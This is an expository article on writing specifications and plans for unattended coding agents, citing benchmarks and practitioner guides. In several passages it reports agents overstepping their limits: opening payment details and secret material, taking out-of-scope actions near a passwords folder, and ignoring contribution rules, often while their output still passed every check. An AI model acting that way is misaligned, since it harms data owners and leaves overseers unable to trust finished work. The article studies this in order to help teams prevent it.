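A long list of instructions is hard to follow completely, even for a model that rarely breaks any one of them. If a model follows each of *k* instructions with probability *q*, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability $q^k$. When *q* is 95%, that probability is 70% for seven instructions but only 14% for 39. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a study of 1,867 projects, found that the median file of standing instructions contains 39. Not every instruction applies to every task, so the real odds are better than 14%.

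In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) found that failures to meet different constraints are nearly independent. Vasileva asked 15 models for short texts that met between one and 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. The chance of meeting all of them fell below one half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Having the model plan first did not help. Letting it correct itself, or taking the best of five attempts, raised that threshold by only one or two constraints.

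These constraints all applied to the same few sentences, which made them harder to satisfy than most of what a coding agent faces. Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested models on easier constraints in 2025, giving them 10 to 500 rules that each required a certain keyword. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that the strongest models' performance held steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined sharply.

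How much of the work each instruction covers also matters. In *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), models drafted documents in which each constraint applied to one section, such as a requirement that the history section be in German. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on these, although some documents had dozens of constraints. On tasks with far fewer constraints that all applied to the whole document, its average fell to 0.71, and no model exceeded 0.85. Adding constraints to other sections barely affected how well the leading models handled a given section.

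If Job B's reports need dates in a special format, that rule belongs in a file the agent reads when it works on the reports. Anthropic similarly recommends a tree of files that load when needed over one file that holds everything.

Newer models did no better on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored no higher than GPT-5.5, and Claude Fable 5 scored no higher than Claude Opus 4.8, whether the constraints covered one section or the whole document. A team that upgrades its agent may therefore not be able to give it more constraints.

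### Why the goal and limits of a task should stay

OpenAI and Anthropic trimmed system prompts, which have to suit every request, but each of their test tasks still had its own goal. Their results therefore do not show that a person can shorten the goal, constraints or success criteria of a particular job. A general rule about comments will be wrong for some users, but a team's rule that the agent must not open the payment details is written for the job it applies to.

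The tasks from the lesser-known projects in Gloaguen and colleagues' study had unusually thorough descriptions. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, so a model rewrote them all into a standard form with six sections, including the expected behavior and a specification. The study therefore found that standing instructions add little to a well-specified task, but it did not test what they add to a vague one.

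OpenAI and Anthropic also list what people should keep. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI names domain context, hard constraints, success criteria and the actions that need approval. For GPT-6.2, it adds a project's conventions and any behavior that other code relies on. Anthropic recommends focusing CLAUDE.md files on a project's traps and giving the reason for an instruction. For example, "NEVER use ellipses" works less well than explaining that a speech program will read the text aloud and cannot pronounce ellipses. The model can apply the reason to cases the instruction does not mention.

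Anthropic still recommends numbered steps where order or completeness matters. In Job C, the live migration, the team should specify that the agent must test the backup before changing any records, because that order is a constraint. For agents that handle payments or financial records, Anthropic supplies more than 250 words of instructions for customers to copy word for word, and the text repeatedly uses the word "never".

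Agents may need such limits more than any other instruction, but they follow some of them badly. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), four coding agents worked on open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had done the work. On their own, they never followed rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it to a person. They opened the file with the rules in only 12 of 347 runs, but quoting the ban to them raised refusals only for GPT-5.5, to 10%. The team should therefore both write down its limits and enforce them in software.

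### Removing instructions one group at a time

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 guide includes a procedure for deciding what to delete. A team starts with a prompt and tools that already work, removes one group of instructions, examples or tools, and reruns its tests. If the results are no worse, the team can leave that group out and try removing the next one. OpenAI advises keeping any example that expresses a product requirement or corrects a measured weakness.

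Most teams add instructions faster than they remove them. Chakrabarti found that the number of instructions in a file more than triples over the file's lifetime, and that about two-thirds of deletions happen when someone rewrites most of the file at once. People hesitate to delete a line when nobody remembers why it is there.

Testing instructions one line at a time can also be misleading. If two lines prevent the same mistake, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both brings the mistake back. Testing every combination of 39 lines would take about 550 billion trials, so it is better to group lines by the mistake they prevent and remove each group together.

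Deciding which instructions a newer model no longer needs requires knowing what each one is for, and only 0.9% of the instructions in Chakrabarti's sample include their purpose. Chakrabarti suggests adding a comment to each instruction explaining the reason for it, and hiding the comments from the agent that does the work. In a simulation in which models maintained the instructions, files with such comments ended up 1.4% larger than necessary, compared with 211% for files without them. Agents followed the instructions equally well in both cases.

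A team also needs enough tests to detect a loss. Khatri estimates that a team needs 120 to 200 tasks to reliably detect a 10-point change in the success rate. Rare accidents are even harder to detect. If a rule prevents harm in one run out of 100, 50 test runs without it have about a 60% chance of showing no harm. Some of the rules Anthropic dropped had guarded against worst cases such as deleted files, and "no measurable loss" on coding tests is weak evidence that those cases won't occur. Teams can use tests to decide which rules about style and procedure to drop, but they should keep a rule against, for example, invoicing closed accounts even if every test passes without it.

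## What an agent cannot work out for itself

A specification can safely omit whatever the agent would find in the files or guess correctly. To learn which omissions do harm, two research teams removed parts of complete instructions for various tasks and compared the results. Agents usually left the work visibly unfinished when the goal was missing, but they usually finished it when the constraints were missing, so nobody would have had a reason to look for a problem.

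### Removing the goal, the context or the constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) adapted 48 tasks from two existing tests of agents, including compiling a sales report, scheduling a meeting, setting folder permissions and repairing a broken Python installation. Each task had a complete request and six weaker versions. Three of these each left out the goal, the context or the constraints, and the other three each made one of them ambiguous. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

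In one task, the complete request was to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request was to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal only named the file. In the sales report task, the version without context left out which data source to use and how to submit the result. In the meeting task, the version without constraints left out a ban on opening protected profiles and credentials.

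Programs then checked whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had kept to the constraints. A run succeeded only if it passed both checks. The programs always checked against the complete request, even when the agent had received a less complete one.

| What the agent received | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
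| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| No goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| No context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
| No constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Without a goal, agents mostly did little work. In 80.0% of those runs they broke no constraint but didn't complete the task, and in 31.8% they asked for information or permission. Someone returning to such a run would soon see that something had gone wrong.

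Gaps in context increased token use the most. Agents used 69% more tokens with ambiguous context than with a complete request, probably because they searched for possible sources and compared them. These gaps are also harder to notice. Some agents stopped without submitting anything, but a sales report built from the wrong data can look correct.

When the request left out the constraints, agents completed slightly more tasks than they did with the complete request, but every completed run broke at least one of the missing constraints. Another 17.8% of runs broke a constraint and left the task incomplete. The remaining 4.7% kept to the constraints but didn't complete the task, so no run succeeded.

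### Work that looks finished

One of the tasks was to write a report on a website's access logs. With two of the harnesses, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 12 reports, six from the complete request and six from the version with ambiguous constraints. All 12 were identical to the last byte, but in five of the runs the agent had broken the constraints, and in at least two of those it had read secret material it didn't need. A reader could identify those five runs only from the record of the agent's actions.

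The same could happen in Job B, the overnight build of a new customer service program. Suppose nobody tells the agent to stay out of the payment details, and it opens them to make realistic test data. The search page would still find the right customer in all 200 test cases, so the team would have no reason to suspect that the agent had opened the payment details.

An agent tends to notice a missing goal because it has nothing to aim at, but it can keep working without a constraint. Agents asked a question in only 4.9% of the runs without constraints, compared with 15.6% of those without context. Huang and colleagues also looked closely at the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. It failed to take the task's final step, such as submitting a report, in 71.7% of runs without a goal and 37.7% of runs without context, but in only 2.9% of runs without constraints.

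### How far to trust these numbers

The agents had to obey rules that nobody had told them, which makes the zero in the table less surprising. Some of the weaker requests also misled them. The complete request for the meeting forbade opening a packet of validation material, and the tool's description warned that the packet exposed credentials. In the version without constraints, the description omitted the warning and the request encouraged the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, so a new employee with the same instructions would probably have opened the packet too.

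The agent couldn't recover the missing goals from its tools either, and the instructions for drafting the weaker versions included a check for this. The table therefore shows what happens when an agent can't find something, but not how often ordinary requests have such gaps.

Runs also had a 300-second limit, which 4% to 10% of them reached, depending on the version. Excluding those runs barely changes the comparison. But a test this short can't show how a wrong guess affects later work in an overnight run, or whether an agent with more time would have found the missing context.

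Nobody answered the agents' questions, either. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. This raised the estimated success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the request lacked a goal and from 19.4% to 29.1% when it lacked context, but only from zero to 3.2% when it lacked constraints. These estimates err on the high side because they ignore any constraint the agent broke before it asked.

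Agents overstep much less often when nothing in the request encourages it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code ordinary chores, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Each request came in two versions, with and without a paragraph on what the agent was allowed to touch. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from zero to 17.1% for the Chinese model GLM-4.6. In a larger test that also varied the wording and the files, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. These agents therefore respected unstated limits in most runs, but whether that is good enough depends on how much damage they could do in the rest.

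Stating a limit usually helps but doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), a written project rule stopped the unwanted behavior in two models, but a third still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs.

### Deciding whether a detail is worth writing

Nobody has time to write down everything, so it helps to know which details an agent can do without. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, developed a method for finding out. They took long tasks from three benchmarks and had a model pick out the details in each request, such as a file name or a threshold. The model scored every detail 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task fails if the agent gets it wrong) and for guessability (whether the agent could recover it). These scores give a priority:

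$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

A detail scores 1 if it is essential and impossible to guess, and 0 if the agent is certain to guess it, however essential it is.

These scores are only predictions, so the team also tested them. They deleted one or two details from a request, ran agents on it several times and recorded which of the task's checks each run passed. They then sorted the gaps into three classes:

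- An outcome-critical gap makes every run fail.
- A divergent gap lets some runs succeed, but the results vary.
- A benign gap makes no difference, because every run reaches the same successful result.

The researchers set aside a fourth group, in which the deletion had created a different but valid task. If somebody removes the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34", the agent will correctly find all users. In one batch of 233 deletions, 146 gaps were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 had created new tasks. The researchers had favored important details when choosing what to delete, so random deletions would do less harm. The 18 new tasks matter to anyone who leaves an agent unsupervised, because the agent would follow its instructions correctly and report success, even though the user had wanted something else.

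The finished test has 285 incomplete requests. In the part that uses a wide range of software tools, five models from late 2025 succeeded at least once in three attempts on an average of 96% of the complete requests and 44% of the incomplete ones. The figure for incomplete requests rose to 73% when the models could question a simulated user. The corresponding figures were 66%, 30% and 37% for office work, and 91%, 73% and 79% for software repairs. These averages depend on the mix of gaps, which Pu and colleagues chose, so the results by class are more useful. In the tool-use part, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% of the requests with outcome-critical gaps, 73% of those with divergent gaps and 90% of those with benign ones. An unattended run gets only one attempt, so it would succeed less often.

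In the same part, the models succeeded on about half of the requests that lacked one detail and 39% of those that lacked two. The comparison is rough because the requests were different, but the first missing detail seems to account for most of the drop in success. Supplying only one of two important missing details may therefore help less than a team expects.

Some missing details were much easier to guess than others. The models still succeeded 75% to 92% of the time when the missing detail was background knowledge, such as the meaning of a technical term, although only 12 requests were of this kind. They succeeded less than half the time when it was a data source or a threshold. This is probably because a model's training data covers most technical terms but can't include details such as which of a company's files is current.

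Describing a detail vaguely can be worse than leaving it out. In the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of requests after Pu and colleagues deleted a detail, but on only 19.2% after they replaced it with a phrase such as "the file". They suggest that an agent may notice when information is missing, whereas a vague phrase leads it to make a confident but wrong assumption. Huang and colleagues found that omission did more harm than ambiguity, probably because their ambiguous requests kept more real information, such as a ban on material that was clearly secret. A writer who doesn't care about a detail should tell the agent to choose, because "use a suitable format" implies that there is a right answer.

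A team can apply the three classes without an experiment by imagining three competent contractors who receive the request and can't ask questions. The team should write down any detail that all three would get wrong, and can leave out any that all three would get right. If the contractors would differ on a detail, it is worth writing down for an unattended run, because the team gets only one of the three results. The answer also depends on the agent, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 45% of the software repairs with outcome-critical gaps, while GPT-5.2 succeeded on none of them.

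One serious weakness of the classes is that they depend on what the checks measure. In Pu and colleagues' test, a "constraint" is a requirement such as a threshold, a date range or a method, and a wrong guess about one usually changes the result. With a prohibition, an agent can guess wrong and still pass every check. If it opens the payment details in all three runs but builds a working search page each time, the gap counts as benign. So for each detail, a team also has to ask whether its tests would expose a wrong guess.

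This is how some details of Job B might score:

| Detail | Criticality | Guessability | Priority | Would the tests expose a wrong guess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database structure must not change | 1 | 0 | 1 | No, the migration would fail later |
| Status 7 means a closed account | 1 | 0 | 1 | Only if a test includes a closed account |
| Searches must take under two seconds | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
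| The payment details are off limits | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| The monthly report keeps its current format | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Tests belong in the project's test folder | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The payment details and the report format have the same priority. But if the team has time to write only one, it should write the payment details, because someone would notice a wrong report format in the morning.

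### Why no specification can be complete

Such a list will miss something, however carefully a team makes it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing instructions for an AI system with contracts between people. A complete contract would specify what each side owes the other for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers concluded decades ago that people can almost never write one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves terms unstated. Neither side expects delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

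Job B's specification will be incomplete for four reasons. First, people can't foresee every circumstance. Nobody on the team remembers that some colleagues type card numbers into the notes field, which puts payment details where the agent is allowed to look. Second, some circumstances are foreseeable but would take more effort to cover than they are worth, such as the sort order of every column. Third, some things are too hard to describe or verify. The team can't define "pleasant to use" in a way a program could test. Fourth, the two sides sometimes leave a point open because they will know more later. Staff will know which searches they need only after they have tried the service.

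Incomplete contracts work because they come with implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot will knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it, because they expect that breaking it would mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

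Adding "never break anything" to the instructions wouldn't be enough. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the vase doesn't matter, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will stop them from recovering. Each added rule needs exceptions for the settings where it is wrong, and the writer can't list all of those either.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about reward functions, the numerical scores that guide an AI system's training, at a time when a system would take account of vases only if somebody had included them in its reward function. Today's language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and most would avoid the vase. The argument is therefore weaker now for norms that nearly everyone shares, but it still holds for a norm that only one team knows.

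The economics of contracts also suggests that a specification should state which open questions the agent may decide alone. No contract covers everything, so somebody needs the authority to decide what it leaves open. A specification can assign that authority in a sentence or two.

Success criteria can also omit qualities that are hard to measure. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Economists have shown that rewarding the measurable part of a job can make the rest worse. An agent that works until 200 test searches pass may likewise neglect whether staff can read the results page. The team should keep the test, but also state that staff must be able to read the page, and have a person judge whether they can.

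### What better models can infer

A good new colleague picks up most of a workplace's unwritten rules without being told, and better models may learn to do the same. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this ability in 16 models, using 205 simple-looking requests. These had unstated requirements, for example about privacy, accessibility or the risk of catastrophe, which the agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed only 48.3% of the scenarios. That was in February 2026, and newer models would probably score higher.

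Software can also find some of a project's rules before an agent starts work. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that collects the rules stated in a project's files, infers others from regularities in the code and checks both against the evidence. It records when each rule applies and any exceptions. Such a tool could detect how a team names its files, and perhaps that every program handling customer records avoids the payment table.

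Other norms leave no trace for an agent or a tool to find. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that teams write down the conventions and prohibitions that otherwise exist only "in senior engineers' heads", and review them like any other part of the specification. If people keep correcting an agent's code in the same way, the agent can also draft a general rule for them to approve.

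Whether better models will make a written constraint unnecessary depends on whether the information behind it is in the files. A more capable agent can infer more from the same files. It may recognize that a column of 16-digit numbers holds payment card numbers, or that it shouldn't delete a folder of passwords. But if the migration team agreed in a meeting to rely on the current database structure, and nobody recorded it, no agent, however capable, can learn this from the files. At best, it will recognize that changing the structure could affect someone and leave it alone.

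So far, an agent's success on well-specified tasks has been a poor guide to how well it handles gaps in a request. Of the five models Huang and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete requests, at about 84% and 82%. Averaged over six weaker versions of the requests, they came fourth and fifth, with 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with complete requests but first when the goal was missing. All five models did worse with every weaker version than with the complete request, and none succeeded on any task when the request left out the constraints.

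The harness also made a difference. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses on the weaker requests, but with GLM-5.3 it had the highest success rate of all 20 pairings, at 30.6%. A team therefore can't use a benchmark of complete requests, such as the one behind METR's time horizon, to tell which agent will best handle its own incomplete ones. It would have to try a few typical requests with the exact model and harness it plans to use.

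### A short specification for Job B

Huang and colleagues advise users to state the constraints first, then the required result, and then the inputs and other context the agent needs. They haven't tested this order, but it suits an unattended run because people are more likely to forget limits that seem obvious to them than to forget the goal. Those missing limits are also the gaps that the agent is least likely to ask about and that users are least likely to notice in the finished work.

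After the limits, the result and the context, a short specification needs a line about who decides everything else. Put in this order, and with a few more details, the earlier outcome-first instruction for Job B becomes:

An agent asked to build a customer records service needs to be told the limits, the intended result and any context it cannot work out for itself. It must work only on the copy of the data, never open the payment details, even to make test data, and never copy a card number it finds elsewhere. It must not change the database structure, because the migration depends on it, or send any messages, because the copy contains real customers' addresses. Staff must be able to find, view and edit records while the customer waits on the phone. The service is done when all 200 test searches find the right customer within two seconds, two people cannot overwrite each other's edits unnoticed,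 and the monthly report has the same format as last month's. A new employee should also be able to use it without training; no test measures this, so the people commissioning the service will try it themselves. The agent also needs to know that status 7 means a closed account, although the old manual lists it as active, and that staff use only the newest of the three templates in the reports folder. It can decide everything else itself. Where two choices seem equally good, it should take the one that is easier to undo and record it in the decisions file. If it cannot finish a part without crossing a limit, it should leave that part unfinished and explain why.

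Telling the agent why it must not change the database structure helps it judge borderline cases. Without the reason, it might decide that adding an index to speed up the search doesn't count as a change. If it knows that the migration depends on the structure, it has a reason to look for another way or leave the question for the morning.

The specification's last sentence gives the agent an acceptable way to fail. Without it, an agent that can't meet every criterion within the limits has to either miss a criterion or break a limit, and a broken limit is less likely to be noticed.

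Typing this specification would take perhaps 15 minutes. Most of the 3.6 hours of planning that Job B should get would go into finding out what to put in it, such as what status 7 really means, which may require asking the one colleague who remembers.

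## How to plan with the agent before it starts

An agent can help a team find out what belongs in its specification by quickly searching an unfamiliar project and building rough versions for people to try. Some programmers only ask the agent a few well-aimed questions before a run, while others produce a series of documents and approve each one before any code exists. The two groups disagree sharply about whether the documents are worth having.

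### Searching for the gaps

One routine comes from *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's technical staff. With Fable 5, Shihipar found for the first time that the quality of the work depended mainly on how well the person could clarify what the request left open. The guide contains no measurements and comes from the company that sells the agent, so it is useful mainly as a description of how one experienced user works.

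Planning starts with finding what the person doesn't know to ask about. For example, someone adding a login method to an unfamiliar program can tell the agent how little they know about the login code and ask for a "blind spot pass". The agent then searches the project for facts that would change the request and explains them. It needs to be told what the person already knows so it can pick out what will be new to them. The person has to wait for the search and read the results. The search is also the agent's first look at the files, so a team that wants to keep the agent out of its payment details has to set that limit beforehand.

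Throwaway prototypes come next. They help people discover requirements that they recognize only when they see them. Before the agent touches the real program, Shihipar asks it for a single web page with made-up data, or for four very different designs of the same screen. Rejecting a prototype wastes only minutes of work. Changing a requirement later can be harder, because even a small change can require very different code, and the agent may struggle to undo what it has already built.

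Prototypes only help people who can judge them. While editing a launch video, Shihipar asked for several versions of the colors but didn't know what good color grading looked like, and so couldn't choose. Shihipar then asked Claude to explain color grading.

Shihipar has the agent interview the person about whatever is still undecided, one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the architecture. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents extend their own code, gives an example of the rework such a question can save. A program that searches code for text patterns works well until somebody wants it to match the code's structure, and then its whole design has to change. Taking a minute to ask "What else will this need to search for next year?" could reveal that need before the agent starts.

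An interview takes more of the person's attention than any other step. Ronacher (2025) makes it easier by copying the agent's questions into a text editor, answering them there and repeating this until the result looks right. The agent can also only ask about gaps it notices. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents rarely asked about missing constraints, so the team should state its constraints without waiting to be asked.

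Some requirements are easier to show than to describe. Shihipar recommends pointing the agent at existing code that already works correctly, even in another programming language, and saying what to look for. Code contains far more detail than a screenshot. This takes almost no writing, but the agent may also copy the old code's faults unless someone points them out.

Finally, the agent writes an implementation plan. Shihipar asks it to start with the decisions a reviewer is most likely to change, such as how the program stores data and what users will see, and to put routine changes at the end. After approving the plan, Shihipar starts a new session and gives it the specification, the prototype and any other files, so that the agent has the conclusions without the long conversation that produced them.

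Nobody has published timings for these steps. For Job B, the overnight build, the 3.6 hours of planning might divide like this:

| Step | What it might find | Team's time |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot search | Some staff type card numbers into the notes field | 20 minutes |
| Prototypes | Staff need to search by delivery address | 40 minutes |
| Interview | A second office will use the service next year | 60 minutes |
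| Existing code as a reference | The exact format of the monthly report | 5 minutes |
| Questions to colleagues | Status 7 means a closed account | 40 minutes |
| Writing the specification | Two requirements contradict each other | 15 minutes |
| Reviewing the plan | No test covers two people editing one record | 35 minutes |

Job A, the extra field on a form, needs none of these steps, because the form itself is the prototype. For Job C, the live migration, screen prototypes would be useless, and the team should spend most of its day on the blind-spot search and questions to colleagues.

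### Reviewing the agent's plan

Most coding agents have a plan mode, where the agent studies the project and proposes a plan before changing anything. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes Google's version as read-only, so the agent can search files and ask questions but can't modify the project. Anthropic's course page *plan mode* also says Claude can't edit files until an engineer accepts the plan. But a Chinese news report, 新浪科技's *Plan Mode才成标配，就有人宣布它「已死」* (2026), cites a commenter who claimed to work on Claude Code and described its plan mode as just a prompt that leaves the model's tools unchanged. A team that relies on plan mode to protect its files should test whether it blocks edits.

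People seem to read plans more critically than other requests from an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. A rejection doesn't always mean the plan was wrong, since a user may only want to add a detail. Even so, a plan is a good place to ask for a person's judgment.

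People can approve a long plan without checking it carefully. In *Claude CodeのPlan modeをやめてみる*, an account of giving up plan mode, 竹内 (2026) admits to approving plans because they were long and looked plausible. Claude Opus 4.7 then carried out each plan, including its mistakes. It rewrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the project and mixed two ways of passing data around. 竹内 fixed this by using an interview prompt of a few lines and keeping a written record of each design decision to guide later work.

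A plan can be much shorter. The sample on Anthropic's course page is for a web page that shows insurance customers the status of their claims. Its four headings cover the files that will change, the order of work, the risks and the proof that the work succeeded. The only risk listed is that another system accepts at most 50 requests per second, so the page must store recent answers.

Reviewers should look hardest at a plan's constraints and validation, which agents tend to leave out. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what agents worked out before coding with a checked list of what a good plan for each task would contain. Averaged over six models, Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make the change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. OpenAI's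 Codex covered 65.6%, 49.0% and 37.1%.

A second agent can do some of the reviewing. In his O'Reilly essay, Markus Eisele suggests asking one agent for the smallest specification that would let another do the work safely, listing its assumptions and open questions. A different agent then checks the draft for contradictions, untestable claims, and ways to meet every written criterion while missing the point. For Job B, it might notice that a search page could pass all 200 test searches by showing staff 50 customers at a time, with the right one somewhere among them.

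### A plan that the agent keeps up to date

An approved plan starts to go out of date as soon as work begins. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) offers a template for a plan that the agent revises as it works. A short rule in the project's standing instructions requires the agent to use the template for complex features and large restructurings. OpenAI reports that a very similar document let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

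The template is designed for a reader who has only the project's current files and the plan, such as an agent starting a fresh session. The plan must therefore define any unusual term, repeat every assumption it depends on and name files by their full paths.

Some sections describe the work:

- what users will be able to do afterwards, and how to see it working;
- how the relevant parts of the project fit together;
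- the edits to make, in order, and the exact commands to run, with the output to expect;
- the tests and other checks that show success;
- how to repeat a step safely, or recover if it fails halfway;
- the libraries to use and the interfaces that must exist at the end.

The agent maintains four more sections during the run: a timestamped checklist of progress, a list of surprises with evidence, a log of decisions with reasons, and a review of what it achieved and what remains.

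OpenAI wants each success criterion to describe behavior a person can check. "Visiting this address returns OK" is acceptable, but "added a HealthCheck struct" (code for reporting whether the program is running) is not, because the code could exist and do nothing. Each milestone needs its own check. If nobody knows whether an approach will work, the plan should include a milestone for building a small trial version and state the conditions for keeping or discarding it.

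The template dates from October 2025 and prescribes a lot of procedure, down to where lists may appear. Based on OpenAI's later advice, newer models probably need less of this, but they still need the progress list and decision log to resume work in a fresh session.

The template requires backups before any destructive step but has no section for constraints. A team should add one, since an agent that follows the template could write a thorough plan that never mentions the payment details. Under the template, the agent also resolves ambiguities by itself and keeps going. That suits Job B, where a wrong choice wastes a night. In Job C, it would let the agent decide alone what status 7 means and then act on live records based on its answer.

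### Spec-driven development

Spec-driven development puts similar activities in a fixed order. The person and the agent specify what the software should do, plan how to build it, and split the plan into tasks before the agent writes any code. The person reviews each document before work on the next one starts.

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public projects, almost all of them from 2025 or later. For five decades, software engineers had recommended writing the specification first, but specifications took a lot of work to write and soon went out of date. An agent can draft one in minutes and can read ordinary language, which removes much of that work. It is less clear whether agents also solve the problem of specifications going out of date.

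The tools differ in how much they give people to review. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three of them in September 2025 (*Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, 2025).

Amazon's Kiro is the simplest. According to *From chat to specs*, the seller's own description, Kiro produces one file each for requirements, design and tasks. Each requirement is a short user story with conditions attached. For Job B, one might be "As a support worker, I want to find a customer by phone number", with the condition that when the worker enters a number from the records, the right customer appears within two seconds.

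GitHub's Spec Kit works with many agents and has more steps. Scott Logic's *putting spec kit through its paces* (2025) lists them as a "constitution" of project-wide rules, then the specification, plan, tasks and code. In Böckeler's trial, a single feature had eight files, including one for research and one for the structure of the data.

The start-up Tessl treats the specification as the main product. When Böckeler tried it, each specification file corresponded to one code file, which began with a warning not to edit it because Tessl had generated it from the specification.

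### Whether to keep the specification

Böckeler distinguishes three ways to treat a specification once the code exists. In "spec-first" development, the team writes the specification for one task and then discards it. In "spec-anchored" development, the team keeps the specification and edits it whenever the feature changes. In "spec-as-source" development, people edit only the specification, and the agent regenerates the code.

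It isn't always clear which of these a tool supports. GitHub promotes specifications as documents that evolve with the project, but its Spec Kit creates a separate branch (a working copy of the project for one change) for each specification. Böckeler concluded that a Spec Kit specification lasts only as long as the change it describes.

A discarded specification can't mislead anyone later, but the reasons recorded in it are lost too. If Job B's team deletes the file, an agent working on the service next year will have no record of why the service avoids the payment details. A specification that the team keeps has to match the code as it changes, and few teams seem to check this for long. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study mostly described comparing the two when they completed a change, and seldom afterwards. Many also put implementation details into their specifications, which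 may help the agent build the software but are the first part to become false when the code changes.

Regenerating the code avoids having two descriptions that disagree, but the same specification can produce different code each time, as Böckeler found when using Tessl. Making the specification more precise helped, but Böckeler then faced the old difficulty of writing one with no ambiguity. For Job B, a regenerated search page might pass every test but move the buttons, which would annoy staff who had learned the old layout.

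An earlier method, model-driven development, also generated code from descriptions, which were diagrams or written in special languages. Böckeler worked on several such projects and says it never caught on for business software because it was too rigid and took too much effort. Language models remove the need for a special language. But with a special language, software could check whether a description was complete and consistent, and the same description always produced the same code. Böckeler worries that regenerating code from ordinary prose could be both inflexible, like the old method, and unpredictable, like language models.

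A sensible compromise for most teams is to keep the specification's goal, constraints and reasons, turn its success criteria into tests, and delete the rest. Unlike the other parts of a specification, tests fail visibly when the code no longer matches them.

### Whether the documents are worth having

Eisele argues for specifications because a vague prompt leads to rounds of correction, and a person judging each round gets tired or hurried, while a test applies the same standard every time. Eisele also points out that slow human work used to expose vague requirements by accident, when a reviewer or tester noticed a case nobody had described. But an agent can build a plausible system before the team has agreed what the system is for. Eisele doesn't measure how much work the corrections take.

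Böckeler often writes a specification before using an agent and values the general idea, but objects to the tools. Kiro turned one small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files for a medium-sized feature that Böckeler never finished the feature. Böckeler estimated that ordinary work with an agent would have delivered it in the time it took to run Spec Kit and review its output, and would rather review code than all those documents.

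The documents also gave less control than they appeared to. Spec Kit's research step correctly described classes (units of code) that already existed in the project, but the agent mistook the description for a list of things to build and created them all again.

Better models have probably weakened this last objection, since Böckeler tested the tools more than a year ago. The burden of reviewing has persisted. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, which included interviews with 21 practitioners between May and September 2026, people reported that agents were more reliable but that planning and review took more work. They used the method selectively, mainly for new features, which fits Böckeler's complaint that a fixed sequence suits few sizes of problem.

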